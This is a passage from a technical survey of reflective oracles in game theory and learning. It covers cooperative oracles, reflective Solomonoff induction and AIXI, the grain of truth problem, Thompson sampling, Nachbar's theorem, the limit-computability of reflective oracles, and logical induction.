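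This procedure can fail with infinitely many players, because there may be no group to start with. The post gives an example with one player for every integer, positive or negative. Each player wants to output 1 with the highest possible probability, but must use half the probability of the player before it, unless that probability is 0. In any consistent outcome, either everyone's probability is 0 or there is a first player with a positive probability. In both cases, some player with probability 0 could gain by switching to a positive probability, so every consistent outcome can be improved on.

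The post therefore also accepts outcomes that are limits of optimal ones for each player. A cooperative oracle in this weaker sense always exists, but the outcome in which everyone's probability is 0 now qualifies. It is a limit because any given player's probability shrinks toward 0 as the chain starts at probability 1 with an earlier and earlier player. Garrabrant defends the standard as the most one could hope for, since the players have only roughly continuous access to each other's behavior, but the guarantee is still weak because it allows the worst outcome for every player.

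A reader raised an objection that seems more damaging. Suppose the hostile third party must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one of the two prisoners and can choose which. The prisoners now depend on the third party, so every outcome with p = q counts as optimal again. Intuitively, the prisoners should still ignore the third party. Garrabrant agreed that this notion of dependence was too crude and said the group had not worked out how to fix it.

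### From strategies back to oracles

The fair-set argument selects strategies for the players but does not show that some reflective oracle would make their programs play those strategies. Theorem 2.1(ii) proves that such an oracle exists for agents who play best replies, but cooperative oracles need other kinds of agents.

*Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) reports a proof for players whose strategies vary continuously with the other players' strategies, and calls this continuity by far the most unrealistic of its assumptions. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player's best reply jumps from heads to tails as the opponent's probability of heads crosses 1/2. A continuous strategy would have to shift very quickly between the two instead of jumping.

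Kakutani's theorem requires each player's set of acceptable responses to be convex. If we drop the assumption and define this set as the strategies that the player's program plays under different oracles, it may not be convex. The post gives a counterexample in which player A flips a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and makes move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B asks again, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0.

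The oracle may return 1 with any probability x, so B makes the three moves with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. The values x = 1/2 and x = 1 give (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0). No oracle makes B play the strategy halfway between these, (0.625, 0.125, 0.25), because move 1 has probability 0.625 only when x is about 0.79, and move 2 then has probability 0.166 instead of 0.125.

Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor planned to turn it into a formal paper. When a reader later asked whether the paper existed, he pointed to another forum post.

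### Avoiding the choice

*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure in which the players find a Pareto optimum themselves, so no oracle has to select one. The procedure divides the space of outcomes into small cells, which the players eliminate in rounds. In each round, a random draw gives each player some of the cells already eliminated. The player's strategy must keep ruling these out and may rule out more, starting with the cells the player likes least. All players rank one cell above another if it is a Pareto improvement, so the last remaining cell must be Pareto optimal among the cells' center points.

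A commenter pointed out that this outcome may be far from optimal in the full game. The procedure might end at a cell whose center gives three players 2, 2 and 3, even though another cell's center gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, and a point near that center gives them 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller does not guarantee a better result. The post's author suggested a weaker goal, an outcome for which no alternative makes every player better off by more than a small amount.

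Another approach is to let the oracle's answers be correlated, as described earlier, which makes the set of consistent answers convex. In the original coordination game, a shared coin toss can then decide whether both players play 1 or both play 0, giving each an average payoff of 3/4. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* shows that the set of correlated equilibria also varies with a game's payoffs in the way Kakutani's theorem requires. These properties make it easier to analyze how the answers respond to changes in the agents, but allowing correlation adds possible outcomes instead of narrowing them down.

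According to a comment under the bargaining post, the work on cooperative oracles originally aimed to find an agent with two properties, or to prove that no such agent exists. The agent would cooperate with copies of itself whichever reflective oracle they shared, and no opponent could exploit it on average, even slightly. Mutual cooperation between copies would then not depend on choosing the right oracle.

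## Can agents that start out ignorant of one another learn to predict one another?

So far, each agent's world program has contained the exact code of every other agent. Suppose instead that an agent knows only that the others run some program, and has to work out which by watching them. If the agents share a reflective oracle and know the game they are repeating, they learn to predict one another, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game either, they also have to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that seem to them worse than the alternatives.

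### Predicting with every program at once

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, applies this method to infinite sequences of bits. Every program that prints such a sequence is a hypothesis, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. If any program produces the sequence, the forecasts converge on the right answers.

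AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent based on Solomonoff induction, chooses actions as well as making predictions. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that compute the next observation and reward from the history so far. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is a program of the kind it uses as hypotheses. If Solomonoff induction were a program, a variant of the liar machine could run it and print whichever bit it gave the lower probability. Since this variant would also be a program, the predictions would have to converge on its output, yet they would favor the wrong bit every time. Solomonoff induction can't be computed because some hypotheses run forever without printing another bit. The predictor needs to skip these, which takes a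 halting oracle that the hypotheses don't have.

AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to AIXI's choices. AIXI therefore can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor let every hypothesis consult a reflective oracle. A hypothesis is now an oracle machine that takes the bits so far, x, and returns the next bit. Since some of these machines never halt, the predictor replaces each one with the machine that imitates it by binary search, which always halts. Reflective Solomonoff induction then works as follows:

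1. Draw a machine N at random according to the prior.
2. Use the oracle to find the probability that N would have produced x. Accept N with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
3. Run N on x and output the result.

This technique, rejection sampling, accepts each machine in exact proportion to its Bayesian weight, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the evidence. Suppose the prior is split evenly between a fair coin and a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9, and the first two bits are both 1. The procedure accepts the fair coin with probability 0.25 and the biased one with probability 0.81. About 76 percent of accepted draws are then the biased coin, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability about 0.81.

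An oracle machine can carry out every step of the prediction, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor prove that the predictor's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities in any environment that an oracle machine can compute. This includes an environment that queries the oracle to find which bit the predictor assigns the higher probability, then outputs the other bit.

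Suppose the predictor currently gives that environment, which is the true one, a weight of 0.2, and its other hypotheses assign an average probability of 0.4 to a 1. If the environment prints 1 with probability e, the predictor's forecast probability of a 1 is 0.2e + 0.32. A forecast above 1/2 would require e to be 0, but then the forecast would be 0.32. A forecast below 1/2 would require e to be 1, but then the forecast would be 0.52. The forecast must therefore be exactly 1/2, which makes e 0.9.

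The predictor is still badly wrong at this stage, but its weight on the true environment tends to grow, which closes the gap. The table keeps the other hypotheses' average at 0.4.

| Weight on the true environment | Forecast for a 1 | Actual probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | about 0.505 |

Sometimes no value of e can bring the forecast to 1/2. If the other hypotheses' average is 0.7 and the weight on the true environment is 0.2, the forecast is at least 0.56, so the environment prints 0 for certain. Observing that 0 raises the weight on the true environment to about 0.45.

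Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor define a reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had already studied whether players in general learn this about one another.

### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move and has a prior over the others' strategies. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. If the priors are compatible with the strategies the players choose, Bayesian updating eventually makes their predictions accurate, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

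The priors are compatible in this sense if each gives positive weight, however small, to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because what the others do depends on their own priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies such that a player who considers all of them possible has a best strategy that is also in the class.

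A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium has the property but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every strategy in it positive weight.

A small class that does work comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy g_t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes g_∞, which never defects first. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers.

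Suppose each player believes that the other is playing one of these strategies. Once either has defected, both expect defection forever, and the best reply is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. With the payoffs from the previous section, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 2. Suppose also that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that a player is sure its opponent will cooperate now but thinks the opponent will defect next round with probability h. Defecting now earns 2 and then nothing. Cooperating now and defecting next round earns 1 + 1.8(1 − h) on average, which is more if h is below 4/9, so the player cooperates at least until h reaches that level. Whichever round it picks for its first defection, it is playing one of the grim triggers.

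Leike and colleagues note that the property no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who suspects it faces tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after both have defected, in the hope that the opponent will follow, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

### A class large enough to contain its own best replies

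The set of all strategies that ordinary programs can carry out doesn't work as the large class, although it is the natural candidate. Some programs never halt and so don't specify a strategy, and a Bayesian that considers every remaining strategy is not itself a program.

A reflective oracle completes the output probabilities of machines that may not halt, so a list of all oracle machines is also a list of strategies. The list includes every strategy that a machine can compute with or without the oracle.

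The class also contains best replies. If an oracle machine can compute a player's environment, meaning the game together with the other players' strategies, then the player can estimate the value of each action, its expected total of discounted rewards, to any precision. It only has to look a finite number of rounds ahead, because discounting limits how much all the later rounds together can add.

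The player can't detect exact ties from estimates, so it then asks the oracle about a comparison machine, as the agents in one-shot games do. This gives the player a best reply, which may be random when actions tie. Leike and colleagues point out that a deterministic best reply also always exists, but that oracle machines typically can't compute one.

### A mixture that consults the oracle about itself

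A player who doesn't know the other strategies also needs a belief about them. If that belief is a strategy in the class, an oracle machine can compute the player's environment, and the player's best reply is in the class too.

Wyeth and colleagues construct such a strategy, which they call ζ (zeta). It dominates the class, meaning that for every strategy π in the class there is a constant c above 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. Domination makes learning possible. If c is 1/1000 and the opponent always plays heads, a player who uses ζ can't keep giving heads a probability of only 1/2, because after ten rounds the player would have given the opponent's actions a probability of 1/1024, which is below the minimum of 1/1000.

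If the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them to any required precision, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies. But weights based on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, usually sum to less than 1, and programs can only approximate them from below. A forecast is then hard to compute because it is the mixture's probability for the actions so far followed by the next one, divided by its probability for the actions so far. When a program can only approximate both probabilities from below, its estimate of the ratio may be too high or too low, and it has no way to determine which.

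Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that uses the oracle to find the denominator:

1. Q obtains its own text, by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It uses binary search to find D, the probability that Q's own completed strategy gives to the actions so far. It does this by querying the oracle, without running itself.
3. For each possible next action a, it goes through the list of strategies. For each strategy, it multiplies the prior weight by the probability of the actions so far, divides by D, and multiplies by the probability of a. It adds up the results, approaching the total for a from below.
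4. It outputs each action with a probability equal to that action's total. If the totals sum to less than 1, Q runs forever with the remaining probability.

The completion of Q is ζ. The definition is not circular, because D concerns only earlier rounds. In the first round, D is 1.

The proof of domination is short. When a is added to the sequence, ζ gives the longer sequence a probability of at least D times the total for a. The two D's cancel, leaving the weighted sum of all the strategies' probabilities for the longer sequence. This sum is at least any single strategy's probability times its prior weight, so c is the prior weight. The same inequality, applied to the rounds so far, shows that the totals in step 4 never sum to more than 1.

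Suppose the list has only two strategies, one that always plays 1 (weight 0.5) and one that flips a fair coin (weight 0.3). In round 1, Q outputs 1 with probability 0.65, outputs 0 with probability 0.15 and runs forever with probability 0.2. If the oracle splits that 0.2 evenly between the two outputs, ζ plays 1 with probability 0.75.

After a 1 in round 1, D is 0.75. Q then outputs 1 with probability 0.5/0.75 + (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.767. So under ζ, the probability of two 1s in a row is at least 0.75 × 0.767 = 0.575. This equals the weighted sum 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25, as expected from the proof.

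Each player can now use ζ as its belief about every opponent and play a best reply. That reply is in the class, so it has positive weight in the others' beliefs, which solves the grain of truth problem.

### When the players know the game

This class lets Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose all the players in a computable, infinitely repeated game are Bayesian and use ζ as their belief about each of the others. Then, for every ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which the players' actions are distributed nearly as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

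The theorem requires each player to know its own payoffs and observe every other player's actions. Players don't need to know the others' payoffs, or even that the others are rational. But they must all use the same reflective oracle, since the class of strategies depends on it.

The equilibrium is for the whole repeated game, which may have many equilibria. In the example with grim triggers, the players may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to play heads and tails about equally often.

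Neither player aims for this result. Wyeth and colleagues observe that a Bayesian whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors has mostly chosen rock should choose paper rather than randomize as equilibrium theory recommends. A Bayesian never needs to randomize, and these players do so only because their strategies follow the oracle's answers at exact ties.

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately from their own construction. They left the proofs of their multi-agent results to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that the paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. Leike and colleagues constructed a class of environments, but did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs.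 They also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

### When they don't know the game

Now suppose the players don't know the rules or payoffs, or that other players exist. Each sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and considers every environment that an oracle machine can compute. The true environment, which includes the other players, is one of these, so each player's prior still contains a grain of truth. But a Bayesian player may never collect the evidence it needs to learn to predict the others.

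Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesian agents playing repeated Matching Pennies without knowing it. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins when the coins match, which happens in two thirds of the rounds. Either agent could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern. But each has a "dogmatic" prior that gives very high weight to worlds where any departure from its own pattern means zero reward forever. As long as the pattern earns something, departing from it seems too risky, so neither agent finds out that the danger isn't real.

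The 2016 paper's remedy is Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Instead of averaging over its hypotheses, the agent picks one at random according to their current weights and acts as if it were true:

1. Draw an environment at random from the posterior, the weights as updated on everything seen so far.
2. Follow the best strategy for that environment until only a small fraction ε of the total discounted future remains.
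3. Return to step 1 with updated weights and a smaller ε.

If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.01, step 2 lasts 44 rounds. An agent in the example will sometimes draw a world where departing from its pattern is harmless and profitable, and it will then depart from it for long enough to see what happens.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best it could get from that point on shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use oracle-computable strategies with this property, then for every ε the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. This holds for any game that an oracle machine can compute, whether or not the game repeats. For a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable.

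This guarantee has three limitations. A Thompson sampler does not maximize expected reward according to its own beliefs, so the players in the theorem are not fully rational in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. The theorem also compares an agent's performance only with what the agent can still achieve, so if it explores its way into a trap where every action earns zero forever, anything it does there counts as optimal. Finally, the players need not learn what the others would do in situations that never arise, so their strategies may respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

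The 2025 proof by Wyeth and colleagues also assumes a prior that a program can estimate to any precision and whose weights sum to 1. Solomonoff's weights don't sum to 1. In 2016, Leike and colleagues had dismissed this as unimportant for their Bayesian mixture, but it matters for Thompson sampling because a draw from such weights may fail to produce any environment. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might still not sum to 1.

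### Nachbar's theorem and the diagonal strategy

This seems to conflict with several impossibility theorems. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy its opponent was certain it would not choose.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple example. Each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability q in every round, but doesn't know q. Either could learn any such q by counting how often the other plays heads. But a player who counts will respond to the count, so its own probability of playing heads changes with the history. Each player is therefore wrongly certain that the other follows a simpler strategy than its own.

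The general proof uses what Nachbar calls the evil twin of a strategy σ, which is an opponent's strategy that makes σ a mistake for anyone who learns to predict the twin. In Matching Pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy for the matching player computes that strategy's next move and plays the opposite. If a player's beliefs include the evil twin of every strategy its opponent expects from it, and the player can learn to predict any strategy its beliefs include, then none of the expected strategies is optimal for it.

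Letting the players randomize does not avoid the problem. Nachbar's 1997 paper had already shown this for players who care mostly about the present, using the class of all strategies that Turing machines with random devices can carry out. The 2003 paper also shows it for players who both randomize and only approximately optimize.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class violates one of the theorem's conditions, which they call purity. Purity requires that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability. Ordinary programs that can flip coins meet this condition when there are two actions. A deterministic program can estimate the randomized strategy's probabilities to within 0.1 and always take the action with the higher estimate, which has a true probability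 of at least 0.4.

With a reflective oracle, the condition fails for the following strategy s. In round t, s asks the oracle whether the t-th machine on the list would play 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number k on the list, and it gives probability 0 to the action s takes in round k. So no deterministic strategy can do what purity requires.

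This is the diagonal argument from the start of the report, except that here the diagonal strategy belongs to the class. It therefore has its own number, and in the round with that number it queries the oracle about itself. Like the liar machine, it then plays each action with probability 1/2.

I think this reply identifies a substantive difference between the oracle's class and the class of coin-flipping programs that Nachbar had ruled out. An evil twin can still consult the oracle about its victim and do the opposite. But if the victim does the same to the twin, the oracle's answers are random, and in Matching Pennies neither does better than chance.

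### Where the exact ties come from

Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff in Matching Pennies before play begins. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same value to it, which now has probability zero, so the players don't randomize. If each could predict the other, one would exploit the other's predictable moves, and the other would stop making them. Therefore the players either fail to predict each other or fail to act rationally on their predictions.

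Wyeth and colleagues reply first that their class is countable, so arbitrary real numbers can't enter the payoffs. This is correct but seems irrelevant. If the random numbers had a hundred decimal places instead of infinitely many, all the payoffs would be computable, but an exact tie would still be very unlikely for ordinary beliefs. Even uncomputable payoffs could be allowed, because reflective oracles also exist for machines that can read stored information. But the oracle's answers would then depend on the opponents' payoffs, which Foster and Young's players don't know.

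Their second, more important reply is that many machines on the list sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle decides how to complete them. These decisions affect the forecasts of ζ enough that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

The oracle can also influence machines in a second way, even those that always halt. The table of forecasts above applies here almost unchanged. Suppose player 1 wants to match in Matching Pennies and cares only about the current round. It gives player 2's actual program a weight of 0.2, and its other hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 on average. Player 1 is indifferent only if player 2's program plays heads with probability 0.9. If player 2 is also indifferent, it plays the oracle's answer, and the oracle can return heads 90 percent of the time.

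Player 2 has no reason of its own to play heads that often, and player 1 would do better to play heads if it knew how often player 2 does. The tie exists only because the oracle's answers must be consistent. As player 1 learns, it puts more weight on the true program, and the required probability of heads approaches 1/2.

So the result partly explains equilibrium and partly assumes it. The players start with beliefs that cover every computable strategy, and they learn which programs they face. But the two actions are exactly equal in value because of an oracle whose answers were consistent with the players' programs before the first round, not because of anything the players observe. Nachbar wrote in 2003 that beliefs of the kind Kalai and Lehrer need must have an "equilibrium assumption" built into them, and the shared oracle fits this description.

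Assuming that the players share a reflective oracle is weaker than the classical assumption, because nobody has to pick an equilibrium for the game at hand. But learning can't replace this assumption. If player 2 consults a different reflective oracle, its actual strategy may be outside player 1's class of strategies, and player 1's prior may contain no grain of truth.

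## Can a reflective oracle be computed or approximated?

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, or even estimate them to a precision chosen in advance. But for some reflective oracles, a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities, although nobody running it can tell how close the current guess is. If we only need answers to a suitable finite set of queries, a program can find them, but it may be very slow.

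### Four levels of computability

Wyeth and colleagues use four levels, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Level | What some program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the exact value and stop | The number of 1s in a text |
| Estimable | Give the value to within any error the user names | The square root of a number |
| Lower semicomputable | Produce rising guesses that converge to the value | The probability that a coin-flipping program halts |
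| Limit-computable | Produce guesses that converge to the value, in any manner | The probability that a coin-flipping program runs forever |

The last level is much weaker than the second. Whether a program halts is limit-computable, because we can run the program, guess "no" for as long as it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but running the program never confirms a correct "no".

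The first existence proof gave no method for finding the oracle's answers, so it did not show where the oracle falls on this scale. Each answer depends on infinitely many others, and there was no obvious order in which to work them out. The proof also relied on the axiom of choice, according to Leike and colleagues. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the oracle's probabilities seemed as if they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly uncomputable functions, with the limit-computable ones near the bottom.

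### A search that revises its guesses

In 2016, Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program works through a fixed list of all queries. At stage k, it looks for a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries in which every entry is a multiple of 1/2^k.

1. **Run.** For each of the first k queries, the program runs the machine for at most k steps, following every possible result of its coin flips and oracle calls. If the machine calls the oracle on a query with entry g, the program counts an answer of 1 with probability g − 1/2^k and an answer of 0 with probability 1 − g − 1/2^k. In the remaining cases, the machine stops without output. It also stops without output if it runs out of steps or asks about a query beyond the first k.
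2. **Check.** The totals are cautious estimates of how often the machine outputs 1 and 0. If the total for 1 is above the query's threshold p, the entry must be 1. If the total for 0 is above 1 − p, the entry must be 0. Otherwise any entry passes.
3. **Extend.** At stage k + 1, the program adds one query, makes the grid twice as fine, and lets each old entry move by at most 1/2^(k+1). It looks for an extended table that passes the check.
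4. **Revise.** If no extension passes, the program goes back a stage and tries a different table.

Because the program subtracts a margin in step 1, the check never rejects a table obtained by rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle. (The definition in the 2016 paper has a margin half this size, but one step of the proof needs the full margin, which Wyeth and colleagues use.)

Consider the liar machine, M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Suppose its query about itself comes first on the list and M takes five steps to finish. Before stage 5, M produces no output in the time allowed, so every entry passes. At stage 5 the margin is 1/32, and with entry g, M outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − g − 1/32. If g is below 15/32, this bound is above 1/2, so the entry would have to be 1. If g is above 17/32, the entry would have to be 0. Only 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32 pass. A search that always tries the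 smallest entry first goes as follows.

| Stage | Entry at first | Entry after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 7/16 |
| 5 | nothing passes | 15/32 |

After that, the entry is 31/64, then 63/128, and so on toward 1/2, which is the only consistent answer.

The guess for each stage's table changes only finitely many times. Each table has only finitely many extensions at each later stage, so if it has no endless chain of extensions, all its chains run out by some stage. The search then eventually abandons that table and never returns to it. At least one endless chain exists, because we can round the answers of a true reflective oracle ever more finely.

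The limit is reflective because the margins shrink to zero and the step limits grow. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the cautious total eventually rises above p too, and the check then forces the entry to be 1.

Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive, and the search is an ordinary program. But they need the earlier existence theorem to show that the search never runs out of tables, so the proof still depends on Kakutani's theorem.

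In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to machines with any finite number of output symbols. The symbols' cutoffs must add up to 1, so the program also finds the highest threshold at which the table answers 1 for each symbol, and rejects the table if these thresholds sum to more than 1. For example, it rejects a table if these thresholds are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 for three symbols. It also rejects a table if the lowest thresholds with answer 0 sum to less than 1. As the program covers more thresholds, the two sums approach 1 from opposite sides.

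### Why no program can bound the error

Leike and colleagues compare a limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any point to get a preliminary answer. If the user knew that the table for stage k was final, the answers would be accurate to within 1/2^k, because later moves add up to no more than that. But a slow machine can force a revision at any later stage. In the example, the entry stayed at 0 for four stages before the search had to change it. The search is also enormous, with 1,025^10 (about 10^30) possible tables at stage 10.

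No program can estimate any reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, so a better program could not supply the missing error bound. Suppose one could. Then we could write a machine T that obtains its own text, estimates the probability that the oracle returns 1 to the query (T, 1/2), and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T never calls the oracle or flips a coin, so its output is certain, and the oracle must always answer this query correctly. The true probability is therefore 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. T then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which makes that answer wrong, a contradiction.

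The liar machine doesn't contradict the oracle because each call returns only a random answer, not its probability. Even if a machine calls the oracle a thousand times and does the opposite of the majority, its sample is still random, so its output is too. T, by contrast, would compute the probabilities without any randomness.

The argument also shows that no machine can use the limit-computable oracle to decide halting. If a machine could, it could tell when a sequence of guesses at the oracle's probabilities had settled, by checking whether a search for a later guess that differs from the current one by more than 1/6 ever halts. It could then estimate those probabilities, and a version of T would again produce a contradiction.

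### Above the computable, and sometimes far above

A machine with a reflective oracle can still do things that no ordinary program can. Let D be the diagonal strategy from the previous section, but with a list of only ordinary programs. If an ordinary program could estimate D's probabilities to within 1/3, another could use the estimates to copy D whenever D's action is certain. But the copying program is also on the list, and D is certain to do the opposite of what it does in the round with its number, so no ordinary program can estimate D's probabilities that closely.

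If the oracle is limit-computable, every strategy in the class is too, so Wyeth and colleagues place the class between the estimable and the limit-computable strategies. Some limit-computable strategies are outside the class, such as the one that plays 1 in round t if the t-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Computing that strategy would require the oracle to decide halting.

Because a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, there is a result for games whose rules a program can compute. Leike and colleagues show that players who know such a game have limit-computable strategies that are best replies to one another, even in situations that never arise in play.

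Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Let Z be a machine that takes the text of a program x as input and loops forever. The definition allows any cutoff for Z on each input, so we can choose 1 if program x halts and 0 if it does not. The existence theorem then lets us fill in the other answers. With this oracle, a machine can decide whether x halts by querying the oracle on whether Z outputs 1 on x with probability above 1/2. The oracle therefore can't be limit-computable, by the argument above.

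A counting argument also shows that some reflective oracles cannot be approximated by any program. The cutoffs for Z can follow any infinite pattern of 0s and 1s, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles but only countably many programs. Leike and colleagues' statement that reflective oracles "cannot be used as halting oracles" means that no single machine decides halting with every reflective oracle.

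### A finite set of queries

The task is easier for a finite set of queries whose machines always halt, ask only about queries in the set, and call the oracle a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers, as described earlier. Algorithms can approximate an equilibrium of a finite game to any precision, so they can estimate the oracle's answers.

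This does not conflict with the argument about T, because T can't belong to such a set. To estimate the oracle's answer about itself, T would first have to compute how its own output depends on the oracle. That requires running T, so T would never halt.

If each machine in a set queries the oracle only about machines earlier in a list, we can compute their probabilities one after another without finding an equilibrium. When machines query the oracle about one another in a circle, we do have to find one, and no known algorithm does this efficiently for every game, even with two players. The extra players in the converted game make the problem harder. Twenty queries whose machines make up to ten calls each become a game with 420 players, so a method that checks every combination of actions would have to check 2^420 combinations, or more than 10^126.

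### Pricing a sentence about its own price

A limited reasoner needs a predictor that it can run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that sets prices between 0 and 1 on logical sentences and revises them every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

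Let G be the sentence "the price of G today is below 0.5", with a new version of G each day. If the price is 0.4, G is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 0.6. If the price is 0.6, G is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 0.6. If the price were at least 0.1 away from 0.5 on infinitely many days, one of these traders would make unlimited profits, so the price must approach 0.5. For any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price likewise approaches the threshold.

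The theory only admits traders whose orders vary continuously with the price, so a trader can't sell only at exactly 0.5, where G is false and selling would be profitable. A trader who sells one share at 0.5 and none at 0.49 has to increase the order steadily in between. Suppose another trader buys one share at 0.49 and reduces the order steadily to nothing at 0.5. At 0.495, each trades half a share and the orders cancel. G is then true, so the seller loses what the buyer gains. On later days traders can use narrower ranges, and the price moves closer to 0.5.

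The liar machine also leads to 1/2, but as a real probability, because M outputs 1 on half its runs. G is definitely true or false each day, and anyone who computes the price can find out which. Its price of about 0.5 is still accurate on average in a weak sense. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that a logical inductor's average error keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The share of days on which G is true must therefore keep returning close to one half.

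A logical inductor can also learn about its own prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a self-knowledge theorem. If a price lies between two numbers and is not too close to either, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price lies between them. Like the oracle's guarantee, this one has an exception at the boundary.

Logical induction keeps consistent self-reference and replaces the oracle with an ordinary program, but its guarantees concern only the long run. There is no useful limit on how many days the prices take to become accurate. Two players who used logical inductors to predict each other in a single game would have no assurance that their predictions were even roughly right.

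### Estimates under a time limit

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from the time limit. A reasoner who can't solve a problem in the time available is uncertain about the answer, so Kosoy treats the answer as a random variable and looks for its expected value. Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes and asks whether the smaller one ends in 3. The answer is fixed, but without a fast way to factor the product, a sensible estimate is 1/4, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. An estimator is optimal, roughly, if no other estimator that runs in polynomial time has a noticeably smaller average squared error. (In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

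Kosoy's work on optimal predictors extends this approach to questions that depend on the predictor itself. The liar's question becomes "is your estimate for this question below 1/2?" Any fixed estimate is wrong by at least 1/2. The error can be smaller only if the predictor randomizes, as the oracle does, or if the question depends continuously on the estimate.

Optimal estimators have a limit on running time that neither the oracle nor a logical inductor has in comparable form, but they are accurate only on average over questions drawn from a stated distribution. An estimator can be badly wrong about a particular opponent and still be optimal if such opponents are rare in the distribution.

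### What a predictor with the oracle can learn

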